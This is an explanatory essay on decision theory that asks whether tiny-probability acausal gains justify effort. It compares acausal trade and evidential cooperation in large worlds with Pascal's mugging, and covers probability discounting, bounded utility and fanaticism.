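# Acausal Trade and Pascal's Mugging: Can a Tiny Chance of Gain Justify Effort?

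## Background: gains without contact, and the mugger's offer

Acausal cooperation is a proposal in decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. Its supporters hold that you can gain from agents you will never meet, hear from or affect, because your choice is evidence about theirs or because each side can predict the other. Such a gain is uncertain, and its probability may be tiny. Suppose an act takes effort or resources worth C and brings an acausal gain G with probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise nothing. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, which for this act is εG − C. Anyone who maximizes expected value will therefore act whenever εG exceeds C. The question is whether a positive expected value is reason enough to act when ε is tiny.

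If ε is one half, most people would say the effort is justified. The question is harder when ε is a chance one would ordinarily ignore, such as one in a billion, and εG exceeds C only because G is enormous. Critics then compare the acausal gain to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises so much that expected value favours handing over your wallet. Whether the comparison is fair depends on where ε comes from, which takes some decision theory to explain.

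### Newcomb's problem

Much of the argument about acausal gains goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual version. You may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. You know that a reliable predictor has already guessed your choice. You also know that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both.

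| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose by what your act is likely to cause. The predictor has already acted, so your choice can't change what is in the box. Let q be the probability that the box contains the million. Taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

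Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should judge an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that you perform it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a one-boxer can expect $990,000 and a two-boxer $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

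Newcomb's problem puts numbers to the opening question. One-boxing costs $1,000, the possible gain is $1,000,000, and ε is the probability of the million given that you take one box, minus its probability given that you take both. Under EDT this difference counts, so one-boxing is worthwhile once ε exceeds 0.001. Under CDT it doesn't count, because it reflects no causal effect, so ε is zero. Both theories multiply value by probability, but they differ in which probability they use.

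The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can also grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, while insisting that one-boxing itself is a mistake. EDT also has problem cases. *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a defence of one kind of acausal cooperation, discusses the best known, the smoking lesion. In this case, a hidden condition tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to forbid smoking merely because it would be evidence of the condition. The philosophers Eells and Ahmed have replied that the smoker already feels the urge to smoke, and once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence about her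 health. If they are right, EDT treats a correlation as a reason to act only when the choice provides evidence beyond what the person already knows.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Replacing the predictor with a second player gives the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) built a theory of cooperation across the universe on the case where the two players think alike. The payoffs below are Oesterheld's for the ordinary dilemma.

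| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | you 2, other 2 | you 0, other 3 |
| You defect | you 3, other 0 | you 1, other 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gets you one unit more whatever the other player does, so a causal decision theorist defects. Suppose the other player is a near-copy of you. She might lack one of your childhood memories, play better basketball, or have read the rules in a different typeface. If she makes the same choice as you with probability r, then under EDT cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 3 − 2r. At r = 0.95, that is 1.9 against 1.1. Cooperating is better only when r is above 0.75, so a faint correlation, which was enough in Newcomb's problem, is not enough here. The possible gain in Newcomb's problem is 1,000 times what you give up, while here it is only twice as much.

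Lewis (1979) argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. He observed that the best way to predict whether he would take the thousand dollars is to make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament, and see what it does. The other prisoner is already such a replica, even if nobody uses her to make a prediction. Leslie (1991) imagined an exact double of himself out of reach, in the other half of the universe. If Leslie throws a stone at a bird, his double does too. He called this "quasi-causing" the second throw, and thought it as good as real causation for getting the second bird killed.

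You have what is now called acausal influence on someone you cannot causally affect if your choice is evidence about theirs or is logically connected to it. No signal passes between you. A correlated agent is one who is more likely to choose an option if you choose it. Functional decision theory, a newer rival to CDT from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on the logical connection. Two runs of one program must give the same output, so the program should pick the output that is best for both runs to give. Supporters of the theory cooperate with exact copies. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* concedes that the theory has no precise formal statement yet, so its implications for near-copies are less clear.

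### Two ways of dealing without contact

In acausal trade, two parties with no contact each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Armstrong's *Acausal trade* (2017) describes agents in separate rooms. Each can act only in its own room, each exists only with some probability, and none can be sure what the others value. Suppose Ana's room has good soil but hardly any stone, and she values statues in any room. Ben's room has stone but hardly any soil, and he values gardens in any room. Ana plants a garden because she predicts that someone like Ben would carve statues if, and only if, he predicted that she would plant one. If Ben exists and reasons that way, both get more of what they want. If he does not exist, Ana gains nothing from her work.

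Predicting the other party is the hard part. To know what Ben will do, Ana must work out what he predicts she will do, but that depends on her own choice, which depends in turn on what Ben will do. Oesterheld cites 2014 work by Barasz and colleagues showing that programs with access to each other's source code can sometimes escape this circularity and cooperate. Humans don't have this kind of access to anyone, so discussions of acausal trade are mostly about superintelligent AIs.

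Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) avoids the loop because no one needs to simulate anyone. You cooperate with distant agents because your cooperating is evidence that similar reasoners cooperate too. In Oesterheld's example, you care only about reducing suffering and live in a world where little suffering remains. You can either reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 unit to you, or build a society full of art, science and happy lives, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about those things too. A distant agent cares about art and interesting things. Her world already has most of the ones it could have, but it also contains a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If she thinks as you do, your generosity is evidence of hers, and you each give up a little for something you value much more.

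In ECL, the agents you help need not be the ones who help you. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* (MSR is an older name for ECL) advises helping whichever values you can help most, and expecting that whoever can best help yours will do the same. ECL also needs no technology for modelling minds. Unlike acausal trade, however, it has to assume that your decision is evidence about agents who reason like you but have different goals. The goals must differ because agents who want the same things have nothing to trade.

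ECL requires a large universe because such agents are rare. Oesterheld doubts that acausal influence matters much between people on Earth, because there are too few of us, we usually have better evidence about one another than our own choices provide, and repeated dealings already reward cooperation. A very large universe would contain agents who face nearly the same decision, think about it in nearly the same way, and have other goals. Several ideas in physics imply such a universe, including infinite space, eternal inflation (in which new universes keep forming) and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Oesterheld argues that with enough of these agents, even a weak influence over each can outweigh everything you cause directly. An infinite universe creates a separate problem for anyone who sums value across it, whether or not they accept ECL, because adding to an infinite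 total does not obviously improve it.

### The mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people using magic powers from outside our world, which he claims is a simulation. The arrows are Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with that many layers. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

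Yudkowsky was thinking of a reasoner that follows a formal version of Occam's razor and halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. Such a reasoner would find the stranger's story wildly improbable. But as the notation shows, a short program can specify a gigantic number, so the mugger can raise the number of victims much faster than the probability falls. Even a fraction written as a decimal point, enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1, when multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, still gives pretty much 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky worried about an AI programmed to reason like this, which would have no instinct to laugh the stranger off. He would not have paid the mugger, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory account of what was wrong with the calculation.

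In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into a promise and made the numbers easier to follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value. Pascal sensibly refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that the mugger both has the powers and will keep any promise he makes, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for it.

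C is therefore one day, ε is 10⁻¹⁶ and G is 10¹⁸ days, so εG is 100 days and the expected profit is 99 days. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. Several of his assumptions help the mugger. He believes that twice as many happy days are twice as good, without limit, and he is not averse to risk. He also names one probability for every possible promise before he hears the size of this one. If he had kept insisting, as he did about the 20,000 livres, that bigger promises deserve less belief, the mugger's argument might have failed.

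Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal bliss makes belief in God the better bet. Critics of the wager can object to its infinite payoff. For every god who rewards believers, one can imagine another who admits only atheists to heaven, and as Yudkowsky notes, it is easy to argue that the infinite payoffs on both sides cancel out. The mugging involves no infinities. Bostrom's Pascal worries about them, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Finite payoffs cancel only if their probabilities match exactly, and even a tiny mismatch, multiplied by a vast enough number, outweighs everything else. Justifying Pascal's keeping his wallet therefore requires some other principle, such as treating probabilities below a threshold as zero.

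### Where the small chance comes from

For Pascal, ε is the probability that one stranger is telling the truth, but in an acausal case it reflects at least four separate doubts.

First, the decision theory behind acausal trade may be wrong. If CDT is correct, your near-copy's cooperation is good for you but gives you no reason to cooperate. Oesterheld, who rejects CDT, reports a survey by Bourget and Chalmers in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. These figures make it hard to be confident in EDT, but just as hard to consider it as improbable as the claim of Bostrom's mugger that he comes from the Seventh Dimension.

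Partners may also not exist. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) analyses two types of agent that can each put resources into their own goals or the other's. As they become less confident that the other type exists, each invests less in the other's goals and gives less weight to what it might get back. When value grows with the square root of resources, the gains from trade shrink roughly with the square of this confidence, so halving it removes about three quarters of the gains. The loss is smaller with logarithmic returns. In both cases, G shrinks along with ε rather than staying fixed.

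You may also misjudge what your partners want. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL by Nguyen and colleagues, concedes that humans have almost no hope of deducing an alien civilization's exact values. It puts more trust in broad guesses, such as the guess that agents who think about ECL would rather have more resources than fewer. The Center on Long-Term Risk post suggests starting from the values we find on Earth, because our world probably resembles some others. If you guess wrong, you lose C and help nobody. Because your partners reason as you do, your mistake is some evidence that they have made a similar one about you.

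Finally, the link to each partner may be weak. Douglas Hofstadter, who coined "superrationality" for this style of cooperation, put a 20-player version of the dilemma to friends and colleagues. He expected most of them to see that they would all reason alike. As Oesterheld recounts, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Some of the six had other motives, and one did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. That would hurt ECL more than a general weakness would, because the result in the model that Nguyen and colleagues use depends on the ratio of your influence over agents with other values to your influence over agents with your own.

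Some invented numbers show how these doubts combine. Suppose there is a one in 10 chance that acausal influence matters to rational choice, one in 2 that suitable partners exist, one in 5 that you have understood what they want, and one in 100 that a particular partner's choice follows yours. Multiplying these gives an ε of one in 10,000, which is small but still a trillion times the probability Pascal assigned to the mugger keeping his promise.

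Whether the uncertainty is separate for each partner or shared across them matters as much as the product of the doubts. Separate uncertainty resolves independently for each partner, so one agent's choice may follow yours while another's does not. Shared uncertainty, such as whether acausal influence matters to rational choice at all, resolves once for all partners. Adding partners raises the chance that at least one responds if the uncertainty is separate, but if it is shared, adding them enlarges the possible gain without making it more likely. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* uses this difference to answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, and accepts the charge only for someone who thinks she probably influences no one and has a small chance of influencing everyone.

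Doubt about decision theory is shared across all potential partners, but the other doubts are partly shared and partly separate for each partner. The size of the universe is the same for everyone, while the presence of a suitable agent varies from region to region. You might misread one civilization's tastes, or misread them all because your theory of what evolved creatures value is mistaken. One agent's link to you may fail, or DiGiovanni may be right about agents in general. In the invented example, suppose that the one-in-100 chance of a link is separate for each partner and the other three doubts are shared. If all three shared doubts are resolved in your favor, enough partners could make it almost certain that somebody responds. But the chance of that resolution is one in 100, however many partners there are.

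## The case against acting on epsilon chances

Critics of acting on epsilon chances claim that a chance small enough to ignore in ordinary life is no reason to make an effort, however large the possible gain. Your lottery ticket might win tomorrow, but you would be a fool to plan your life around it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describes someone who borrows £20,000 from a loan shark, "Killer Clive", to pay half the cost of a party celebrating tomorrow's win. A critic can object in the same way to someone who spends years serving the values of distant civilizations in the hope that they are serving hers.

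### A ticket worth more than its price

Most lottery tickets are bad buys whatever one thinks of small chances. Abrams and Garibaldi (2010) explain in *Finding good bets in the lottery, and why you shouldn't take them* that lottery operators pay out less than they take in, so the average buyer loses money. When a ticket for the American lottery Mega Millions cost a dollar, its average return was about 55 cents, according to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*. Even in a draw with a massive jackpot, it was only 74 cents, because huge prizes attract more buyers and winners may have to share. Someone who maximizes expected value will therefore refuse such tickets without a special rule about small chances. The comparison with lotteries gives her no reason to turn down an acausal gain whose expected value outweighs the effort of pursuing it.

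A state lottery's jackpot occasionally rolls over a few times without attracting many more players, and a ticket's expected value can then exceed its price. Abrams and Garibaldi found that even then, an investor should put only a very small part of her money into tickets. For example, suppose a $1 ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $2 million, so its expected value is twice its price, and suppose you value every doubling of your wealth equally. If you own $100,000, the best amount to stake is about five cents.

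The stake is so small because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Acausal gains may not lose value in this way. If the gain is the relief of suffering on another planet, many people would say that relieving the millionth person matters as much as relieving the first. The critic therefore needs a principle for ignoring tiny chances even when acting has the higher expected value, measured in whatever you care about.

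She can begin by attacking a common argument for following expected value, that it pays off in the long run. Over many bets, your average gain will very probably come close to the expected value, but only if there are enough bets for the rare wins to happen. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a case where they almost certainly never do. Satan offers Pascal a coin flip. Heads will create a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Tails will bring everyone on Earth fifty years of excruciating pain, after which Satan will return with the same offer. He can make about 20 million offers before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and the chance that any of them lands heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal follows expected value, so he accepts. The inhabitants of every other planet Satan visits accept too, and the universe almost certainly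 ends up without any joy.

In this story, refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy, even over the longest run anyone will get. Repetition also doesn't make acausal gains more likely when every attempt depends on the same uncertain assumption. If acausal influence doesn't matter to rational choice, it doesn't matter in any of the attempts, however many there are.

### Treating small chances as zero

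Probability discounting means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the early eighteenth century to deal with the St. Petersburg game. You flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n flips you win $2ⁿ. A one-half chance of $2 adds $1 to the expected value, a one-quarter chance of $4 adds another, and so on without end, so the expected prize is infinite. Yet Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. His solution was to ignore the very improbable cases, however much they add to the expected value.

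In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls Naive Discounting, you ignore every outcome whose probability falls below a chosen threshold, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and maximize expected value as usual. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that rationality requires discounting, because people who don't discount can make choices that very probably leave them poor and "on death's door" for no good reason. Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), holds the weaker view that a rational person may discount but need not. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* examines discounting as one of the decision theories in a tool for charitable donors.

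Suppose a day's work on behalf of distant agents has a one-in-20,000 chance of bringing you a gain worth two million days, and otherwise brings nothing. The expected gain is 100 days and the expected profit is 99, the same profit that Bostrom's Pascal expected from the mugger. If your threshold for ignoring small chances is higher than one in 20,000, you ignore the gain and count only the lost day. Raising the gain to two trillion days would make no difference. Doing the work is then a mistake if Monton is right, whereas if Smith is right, you may decline but can't call someone who does the work irrational.

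### Where to draw the line

The naturalist Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a chance at one in 10,000. This was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet, a mathematician, chose one in 144,768. He took the chance that a 47-year-old man would die within 24 hours, subtracted the chance for a 37-year-old, and judged that nobody would worry about the difference. Monton suggests one in two quadrillion, and thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

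| Threshold | Acausal gain (1 in 20,000) | Bostrom's mugger (1 in 10 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | ignore | ignore |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | count | ignore |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | count | ignore |

All three thresholds exclude the mugger, but only Buffon's excludes the acausal gain. Monton's would exclude it only if the chance were more than 100 billion times smaller. You can therefore reject Pascal's mugging by discounting tiny chances and still accept many acausal bets.

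None of these places for the line seems well justified. The post *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* observes that people have said much more about how to respond to muggings than about where a principled threshold would lie. Kosonen doubts that any threshold could exclude all the objectionable choices and no others. Under Monton's threshold, a chance of one in a quadrillion still counts in full, so you would give up any sure good for that chance at a large enough prize. That seems no wiser than doing the same for a chance slightly below the threshold. A vague threshold may make the jump less abrupt, but someone still has to choose roughly where to put it.

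A threshold as high as Buffon's also conflicts with ordinary prudence. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash less than once in a million flights. Yet airlines use planes that can land on one engine, and pilots practise in simulators for a failure that most of them will never see. Astronomers search for asteroids big enough to wipe out much of life on Earth, although the chance of such an impact is about one in a million per century, or less. In an election with more than 10 million voters, the chance that your vote decides the result may be below one in a million, but many people think voting is worthwhile for the sake of everyone the result affects.

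If these people are acting sensibly, a one-in-a-million chance is not too small to matter when the stakes are high, and neither is one in 20,000. Perhaps some of them are overdoing it. Airlines might spend too much on safety, and a voter might do better to help her neighbours. But showing this would require comparing costs with expected benefits, which the critic of acausal cooperation wants to avoid. Voting is the weakest of the examples, because people also vote to keep democracy working. The examples are also weak evidence about how to treat chances of one in 10⁶⁰, which might call for a different rule.

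The critic could more plausibly ignore only those tiny chances that have no good evidence behind them. Engineers have records of engine failures, and astronomers have long observed asteroids, but nobody has a record of successful acausal trades. The one in 20,000 above is made up, and a serious estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. This objection concerns the quality of the estimate more than its size, and it might justify lowering the estimate, but not to zero.

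### One partner or any partner

Suppose there are 1,000 possible partners. Shared doubts, such as whether acausal influence matters at all, leave a one-in-100 chance that the whole idea works. If it does, each partner independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of following your choice. The chance of influencing a particular partner is then one in 100,000, but the chance of influencing at least one is about one in 158. Under Buffon's threshold, you would ignore the first chance but count the second. Whether you act could therefore depend on how you describe the outcomes, even though the world and the effort required are the same.

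Kosonen discusses this as the problem of individuating outcomes. If you describe outcomes in enough detail, the probability of each one falls below the threshold, even for ordinary outcomes. One remedy is to treat outcomes of equal value as the same outcome. But if one partner would plant 1,000 trees for you and another would plant 1,001, their gifts differ in value, so they still count as different outcomes.

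Tail Discounting does better. You order the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore those at each end, up to a fixed probability. With Buffon's figure, you ignore the best one in 10,000. In the example, about 63 in every 10,000 outcomes include a response from somebody, so most of the possible gain stays in the calculation however finely you describe that gain. If nothing else about the outcomes varies, the relevant chance is the chance of influencing at least one partner.

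*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes other problems with ignoring improbable states of the world rather than improbable outcomes. You become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a much worse one. You will also refuse any bet on the state you ignore. Someone who has set the chance of acausal influence to zero has no reason to pick up a free ticket that pays a million dollars if such influence exists. Kosonen considers letting tiny chances break ties, which would give that person a reason to pick up the ticket but not to pay a cent for it. The revised rule still sometimes prefers options that are worse in some possible cases and better in none.

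Small chances can also add up. On a rough estimate, crossing a British road without looking carries an eight-in-a-million chance of injury, far below Buffon's threshold, but doing it once a day for 80 years carries a chance of about one in five. Anyone who discounts small chances must therefore decide whether to judge each crossing separately or a lifetime of them together. They must also decide whether to judge a day of acausal cooperation or a career of it, although the chance of success grows much less over a career if the main doubts are the same every day.

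The chances can add up across people too. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each of which costs little to use and has a tiny chance of stopping it. One will probably succeed if enough of them try, but if every operator ignores her own tiny chance, the asteroid will almost certainly hit. Kosonen also imagines a man who fires into the air at a celebration. Each person in the crowd gets a moment of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, so shooting looks good for each of them, even though the bullet will very probably hit somebody.

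The operators could ask whether all of them together have a good chance of stopping the asteroid. But then what an operator should do depends on how many other people face the same choice, even if they live in a distant galaxy and the operator has no influence over them. A lone operator should do nothing, while one of a million should fire. Supporters of ECL already consider distant agents in their decisions, but only because those agents' choices are correlated with their own.

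### The chance of making a difference

The chance that an outcome occurs is different from the chance that you make it occur. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, finds that people confuse the two in debates about AI. Some dismiss work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging, and others reply that it can't be one because the risk of catastrophe is high. In Thornley's counterexample, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is still a mugging because the chance that the stranger can change the outcome is tiny. Thornley nonetheless thinks that AI safety is not a mugging, because the people who will decide the outcome are only a few acquaintances away from you.

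One commenter on the post adds that the small size of each person's contribution is no objection if many such contributions together change the result, as with the asteroid. Another points out that the argument is often about what a government should do, and a government is much more likely than one person to make a difference.

The distinction matters just as much for acausal gains. Suppose a distant agent will cooperate with probability 0.5 if you defect and 0.5001 if you cooperate. She is quite likely to help you, but only the one-in-10,000 difference gives an evidential decision theorist a reason to cooperate. So you can't answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by showing that distant agents probably exist and are probably generous.

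Discounters have trouble with this distinction. In Thornley's story, heaven has a probability of about one half whatever you do, so neither Naive nor Tail Discounting excludes it. A discounter who uses either rule will count the stranger's tiny addition to that probability in full and hand over her wallet. She could ignore the improbable state in which the stranger is telling the truth, but whether that lets her refuse depends on how she divides up the states. To refuse reliably, she has to ignore small differences in probability as well as small probabilities.

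If she does, she can be led to pay repeatedly for nothing. Suppose she ignores differences of one in 100 or less. An urn contains balls numbered 1 to 100, and she will receive as many happy days as the number on the ball she draws. You offer to change the prizes so that every ball gives one more day, except ball 100, which will now give a single day. She has a 99% chance of gaining a day and ignores the 1% chance of losing 99, so she pays you a small fee. Yet the new lottery offers the same chances of the same prizes as the old one. You can repeat the offer, each time cutting whichever ball is now worth 100 days to one day and adding a day to the rest. After 100 rounds, every ball is worth what it was at the start, and she has paid 100 fees. With Buffon's threshold, returning to the start would take at least 10,000 rounds, so she would be harder to exploit but no more consistent.

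Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise form of discounting, even one whose threshold varies with the context, leads either to circular preferences like these or to verdicts much like those of fanaticism. Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good.

Discounters can also lose money when they learn something. Kosonen describes a lottery player who holds ticket B, which pays a modest prize for guessing at least five numbers. Ticket A pays a fortune for guessing all seven, but she considers it worthless because its chance of winning is so small. If she learns that she has five numbers right, A will need only two more, and she will gladly swap B for A. She foresees this, and because the swap now looks to her like giving up something for nothing, she pays to prevent it. She could have kept B for free by refusing to swap. Kosonen uses the example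 against the view that you should ignore whatever you know won't happen, but ignoring chances below a numerical threshold leads to the same loss.

Suppose the one-in-20,000 chance of an acausal gain already takes into account a one-in-10 chance that acausal influence matters to rational choice. If philosophers proved that it did, the chance of the gain would rise to one in 2,000, well above Buffon's threshold, and you would do the day's work. Today, however, the chance is below the threshold, so you ignore the gain and count only the risk of losing a day. You would therefore give something up now to stop yourself from acting on the proof.

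Philosophers disagree about how much these results count against ignoring tiny chances. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that fanatics face the general difficulties too, so we can continue to worry little about tiny chances of enormous value. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If Tarsney is right, the critic may rationally turn down many acausal gains but will find it harder to show that others should too.

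### A ceiling on value

The critic could avoid thresholds by limiting how much any outcome can matter. This means bounding utility, which measures how good an outcome is for the purpose of making choices. Utility is bounded if, for some number M, every outcome has a utility between −M and M. This proposal is less unusual than discounting because, as Kosonen notes, the standard axioms of expected utility theory already imply a bound.

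If a day's work sacrifices one unit of utility and no gain can be worth more than 5,000 units, a one-in-20,000 chance of the greatest possible gain is worth a quarter of a unit, so it can justify at most a quarter of a day's work. In general, work is never worthwhile if its probability of success is below the utility sacrificed divided by M, the greatest possible gain. With bounded utility, this threshold falls as the sacrifice gets smaller, whereas under probability discounting a chance below the threshold justifies no effort at all. A person with bounded utility still maximizes expected utility, so she adds up small chances in the usual way and avoids the urn trick.

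She still has to choose the bound. Any bound below 10 quadrillion units lets her refuse to give up a day's happiness to Bostrom's mugger. She needs a bound below 20,000 units to be sure of refusing the acausal gain as well. If a unit is a good day, that means nothing could be worth more than about 55 years of good days. Anyone who thinks saving two strangers' lives is twice as good as saving one will find this hard to accept.

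Bounded utility has stranger consequences near the bound, where further improvements add almost no utility. Kosonen shows that saving some very large number of lives for certain can then be better than saving any larger number with a probability of almost one. A chance of a single extra headache can outweigh an equal chance of a vast number of extra happy lives. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) call a theory "timid" if it recommends passing up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk.

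If utility is bounded, the value of an act can also depend on how much good the world already contains. In another of Kosonen's cases, humanity's past was probably great but may have been mediocre. You must choose between an act that creates very many happy lives if the past was great and one that creates a few if it was mediocre. The second act may be better, because a world with a great past is already so near the bound that even very many new lives add almost nothing.

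The size of the universe can have the same effect as humanity's past, because the very large universe that ECL relies on may already contain a vast amount of good. Suppose you are 99% sure that the universe is large, and under your utility function an extra happy life in a large universe counts for a millionth of what it would in a small one. One act will add 1,000 happy lives through acausal cooperation if the universe is large, and none if it is small. Another will add one happy life if the universe is small, and none if it is large. Measured in happy lives in a small universe, the expected utility is about 0.001 for cooperation and 0.01 for the alternative. You would therefore turn down the cooperative act, even though you were 99% sure it would succeed.

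## The case for following expected value all the way

Some philosophers accept fanaticism, the view that for any probability above zero, a chance at a large enough prize is better than a sure thing. This is the conclusion that critics find absurd. Anyone who maximizes expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to accept it. If the chance is one in 20,000, the gamble is better whenever the prize is more than 20,000 times as good as the sure thing. Fanaticism is a weaker claim than expected value maximization because it doesn't specify how large the prize must be, so you can accept it without multiplying values by probabilities.

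*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) imagines a donor with $2,000. She can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers might run happy human minds for ever. The chance that her donation makes the difference might be one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson intuitively favours the bednets, but argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse problems than accepting it.

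Intuitions about small chances also have a poor record. In studies that Wilkinson cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. Many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one. These results weaken the objection that fanaticism just feels wrong. They should also make us careful with the arguments for fanaticism, since several start from an intuition about which of two gambles is better.

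### The continuum argument

Wilkinson's first argument, which comes from Beckstead, starts with the option of saving one stranger's life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion people seems better, because the added risk of failure is only one in a million. If so, multiplying the chance by 0.999999 again in return for far more lives should be better still, and so on. After about 9.9 million such trades, the chance of saving anybody is one in 20,000.

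Beckstead and Thomas give a version with larger steps. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to make the extra life ten times as long if you give up a thousandth of your chance of getting it, and he repeats the offer each time you accept.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
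| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 1 in 2 |
| 9,899 | 10⁹⁸⁹⁹ | just under 1 in 20,000 |
| 36,823 | 10³⁶⁸²³ | just under 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Suppose that each trade makes your ticket better, and that betterness is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The ticket you hold after two trades is better than the one you held after one, which is better than God's original, so it is better than the original too. By the same reasoning, the ticket you hold after 50,000 trades is better than the original, although you will almost certainly die that night.

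The argument needs only transitivity and a principle Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs, not expected value calculations. Under this principle, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for multiplying your chance of winning by some fixed fraction below 1. The fraction has to stay the same throughout, because if the cuts you could accept shrank from 10% to 1% to 0.1% and so on, a chance that started at 100% would level off at about 89% instead of approaching zero.

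You could reject Minimal Trade-Offs and hold that, below some probability, perhaps a vague one, no prize makes up for a further drop in probability. Wilkinson admits that this may seem a small sacrifice for avoiding fanaticism. The argument also bears less on acausal gains than it first appears to. By the time the devil has brought your chance down to one in 20,000, he is offering 10⁹⁸⁹⁹ years. Even if that chance is worth a day's work, the same chance of gaining two million days might not be.

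Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, argues for a way to weigh the number of people you could save against the chance of saving them in one kind of case. A volcano threatens two islands, and you have the only rescue boat. You are certain to reach the small island, where one person lives, but have a one-in-three chance of reaching the large island, where four people live. If you have lost the address book that says who lives where, each of the five is equally likely to be the person on the small island. Sailing there gives each of them a 1/5, or 3/15, chance of survival. Trying for the large island gives each a chance of 4/5 × 1/3, or 4/15, so it is better for everybody. Finding the address book wouldn't change how many people you can save or how likely you are to save them, so trying for the large island should still be better.

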